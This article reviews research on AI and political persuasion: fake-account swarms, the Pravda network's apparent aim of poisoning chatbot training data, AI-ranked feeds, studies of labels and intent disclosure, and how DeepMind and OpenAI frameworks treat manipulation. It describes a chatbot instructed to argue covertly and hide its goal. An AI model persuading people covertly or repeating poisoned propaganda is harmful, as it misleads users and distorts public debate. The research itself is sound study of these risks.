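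AI makes posts cheaper to write, but a swarm would still need a way to reach the other 99% of users. It would probably do best by joining communities where strangers already talk to each other, as the University of Zurich's accounts did on Reddit. The number of fake accounts is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and investigators would learn more by counting the real people who follow and reply to them.

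Swarms could also do harm without persuading anyone. Thousands of accounts that appear to belong to ordinary angry citizens could harass a journalist or a candidate until that person withdrew from public life.

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think it is mainly aimed at the software that collects text for training language models. If a popular chatbot then repeated the network's claims, they would reach people who never visit those sites. Researchers could watch for this by regularly asking chatbots about false stories that appear only there.

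Schroeder and colleagues propose defending against swarms by constantly monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits. They also suggest an optional "AI shield" that would label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. Attackers would adapt to both defences, and might flood the shield with false reports about genuine users. The aim is to make swarms more expensive to run, since nobody can expect to catch them all.

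### Feeds that AI writes or ranks

Feeds could gain more political influence if platforms used language models to choose posts by what they argue. Engagement-based ranking mostly predicts what a user will click on or reply to. A language model can identify which side a post takes, so a platform could promote one side of an argument about immigration, for example, even if users didn't respond to those posts more than to others.

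Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X showed that a language model can rank posts to make readers a little calmer or a little angrier, depending on its instructions. Political opinions might shift too, as they did when Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's ranked feed.

Filling a feed with AI-written posts would not necessarily have the same effect, because people wouldn't have more time to read and the extra posts would mostly compete with each other. Schroeder and colleagues think ranking software and users might respond by relying on signs of trust such as follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Celebrities and politicians would then gain influence, and ordinary people would lose it. Some users might move to private groups or go back to professional news organisations.

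Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to act against fake accounts before too many users leave. But fake accounts can also raise the activity figures that bring in advertising, so Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep the problem manageable rather than eliminate it. The best sign of growing influence would be a rise in AI's share of the posts people *read*, which could stay low even if AI wrote most of the posts on the platform.

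### Ranking that would make people less angry

Platforms could rank posts by whether people say they are glad to have seen them. They would ask some users to rate posts, train software to predict those ratings, and rank by these predictions instead of by predicted clicks and replies. A user who argues under an infuriating post but regrets reading it would then see fewer posts like it.

Milli and colleagues put together a hypothetical feed of the tweets people most wanted to see. It was less angry than Twitter's own feed but kept the attacks on readers' opponents, so ranking tweets this way could make a feed more pleasant without making it much fairer. However, participants only rated the tweets and didn't use the new feed for weeks.

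A ranking method often called bridging deals with that problem more directly by promoting posts that people on both sides of a political divide like. X's Community Notes, which are user-written corrections under posts, follow a similar principle and appear only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of a post mocking a Republican senator, while 40% of each party approve of a post about repairs to a local hospital. The average of the two parties' approval rates is 45% for the mocking post and 40% for the hospital post, so a feed ranked by that average would put the mocking post first. A feed that ranked each post by its approval in the party that liked it less would put the hospital post first, by 40% to 10%.

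The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues came closer to a real test, although its alternative feeds ranked posts mainly by their content. Promoting constructive posts significantly reduced dislike of the other party only when the feed also demoted outrage, and even then the effect was small. Piccardi and colleagues got a clearer effect on anger by moving hostile posts out of sight. The evidence so far is therefore stronger for demoting hostile posts than for promoting constructive ones.

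A bridging feed could bury a minority's justified complaint because the majority doesn't want to hear it, or rank pleasant posts about dogs above important news that divides people. People may also spend less time on a calmer feed, as they did when Facebook and Instagram replaced ranked feeds with newest-first ones, so platforms might not adopt one voluntarily.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Persuasion drops more when people learn that the AI is meant to change their mind. Four recent studies tested different versions of these disclosures.

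In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing.

In an experiment for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked live with a GPT-5.6 chatbot in July 2026. The chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order not to reveal its goal.

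In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings about political bias in their experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT argued about economics. Some participants read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and some of these also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders.

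The fourth warning was a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. Orchinik and Rand tested it in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). Participants discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

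| What people learned | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | No significant difference |
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No meaningful difference (13.1 points with the label, 12.6 without) |
| The chatbot is an AI, and these are its persuasive instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Cut by about half, to 6.3 points |
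| AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts | DiGiuseppe and Robison | No significant difference |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the opposing party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Cut by 23%, or 28% with the details about its chief executive |
| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | Cut by about 46% |

The shifts in points are simple before-and-after changes, so the differences between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable.

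The evidence on labels isn't unanimous. The 2024 research review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't always match how far the messages change their views. In their study, participants' views changed by nearly 10 points regardless of the label.

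Warnings clearly reduced persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's study, but "half" is a rough description of the effect. The warnings, including a version that also named the side the model would argue for, cut persuasion by 48% on average. In points, the average reduction was 2.1, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The figures differ because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic and then averaged them. The 8.4 is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 16.3.

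### Why intent matters more than the source

Most people don't need a label to know that a chatbot is AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen a label. Nearly a third of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Knowing a chatbot's intent also changes how much a reader should infer from a one-sided list of facts. A reader who thinks the chatbot is neutral might expect it to give ten facts for a policy and none against it 60% of the time if the evidence favours the policy, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing such a list should then multiply the reader's odds that the evidence favours the policy by six. But if the chatbot has been instructed to argue for the policy, it will produce the same list either way, so the lack of opposing facts is not evidence for the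 policy. Learning only that the chatbot is an AI doesn't correct the reader's mistaken belief that it is neutral.

The ten facts may still be true and relevant, so the reader can reasonably remain somewhat persuaded. This would explain why disclosing the intent reduced persuasion without eliminating it.

It would also explain why the two general warnings had such different results. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning described bias as a fault that designers try to correct. Orchinik and Rand's warning said that someone may have given the chatbot a motive, which gives people a reason to wonder what it has left out. Their warning worked about as well as the version that named the chatbot's side, perhaps because people could tell which side it was on once the conversation began.

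People may also resist anyone who tries to influence them. Those who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative. The card revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which could have put people off by itself, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of that detail from the effect of the rest of the card. But even a persuasive chatbot that people knew to be manipulative hardly made them angry. Anger didn't rise significantly, and its average was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 in every group.

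These defences can also stop people from accepting accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was instructed to stay truthful and was correcting beliefs that most economists reject. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A politician who wants supporters to ignore an accurate chatbot could therefore partly succeed by calling it biased. This also supports the argument that political competition limits AI's influence, since a rival campaign can weaken a chatbot's effect without building a better one.

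The law has so far focused on making sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required this of companies since 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a duty to disclose persuasive intent, modelled on European rules that make political advertisers name their sponsors.

Requiring campaigns to disclose the instructions would hurt honest ones, since people who saw the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Foreign governments running secret accounts would ignore the rule. A general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's cooperation, but people might stop noticing it, or any other disclosure, after seeing it repeatedly.

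### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI treat the risk

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a framework that names dangerous abilities and sets out what to do when a model comes close to having them. Google DeepMind's framework treats manipulation as a possible severe risk, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks covered by its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The company had developed new tests for manipulation that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was published in April, and the company's website listed nothing newer in July. Under this version, a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes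 situations and severe, large-scale harm can reasonably be expected as a result.

If a model reached this level, DeepMind would have to add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing it. The framework lets the company consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, so a competitor's weaker safeguards could make a release easier to justify. The framework describes the threshold as exploratory and doesn't define "substantially" in points or standard deviations.

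OpenAI used to rate its models' persuasiveness. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had reached "medium" risk when the company decided to stop evaluating persuasion specifically. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

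Persuasion is clearly measurable, but a gradual change in public opinion probably fails the last of OpenAI's criteria, because people can argue back and change their minds again. DeepMind's framework similarly says that the harm is slow and that society can defend itself. DeepMind treats this as a reason not to require the most expensive protection against theft of the model, whereas under OpenAI's criteria it is a reason to leave persuasion out.

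In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion from the framework unconvincing. Thezvi pointed to the old framework's highest risk level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. If such a model existed, society might have little time to respond. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also objected to the removal.

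When OpenAI announced its 2025 framework, it said it would still address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of covert influence operations. These measures address misuse that the company can see. They don't commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive each new model is, so they may give less warning of a sudden jump in ability. Developers also can't enforce limits on use once they let anyone download and modify a model.

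The framework may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI could bring persuasion back in the new version, although the events behind the rewrite involved hacking.
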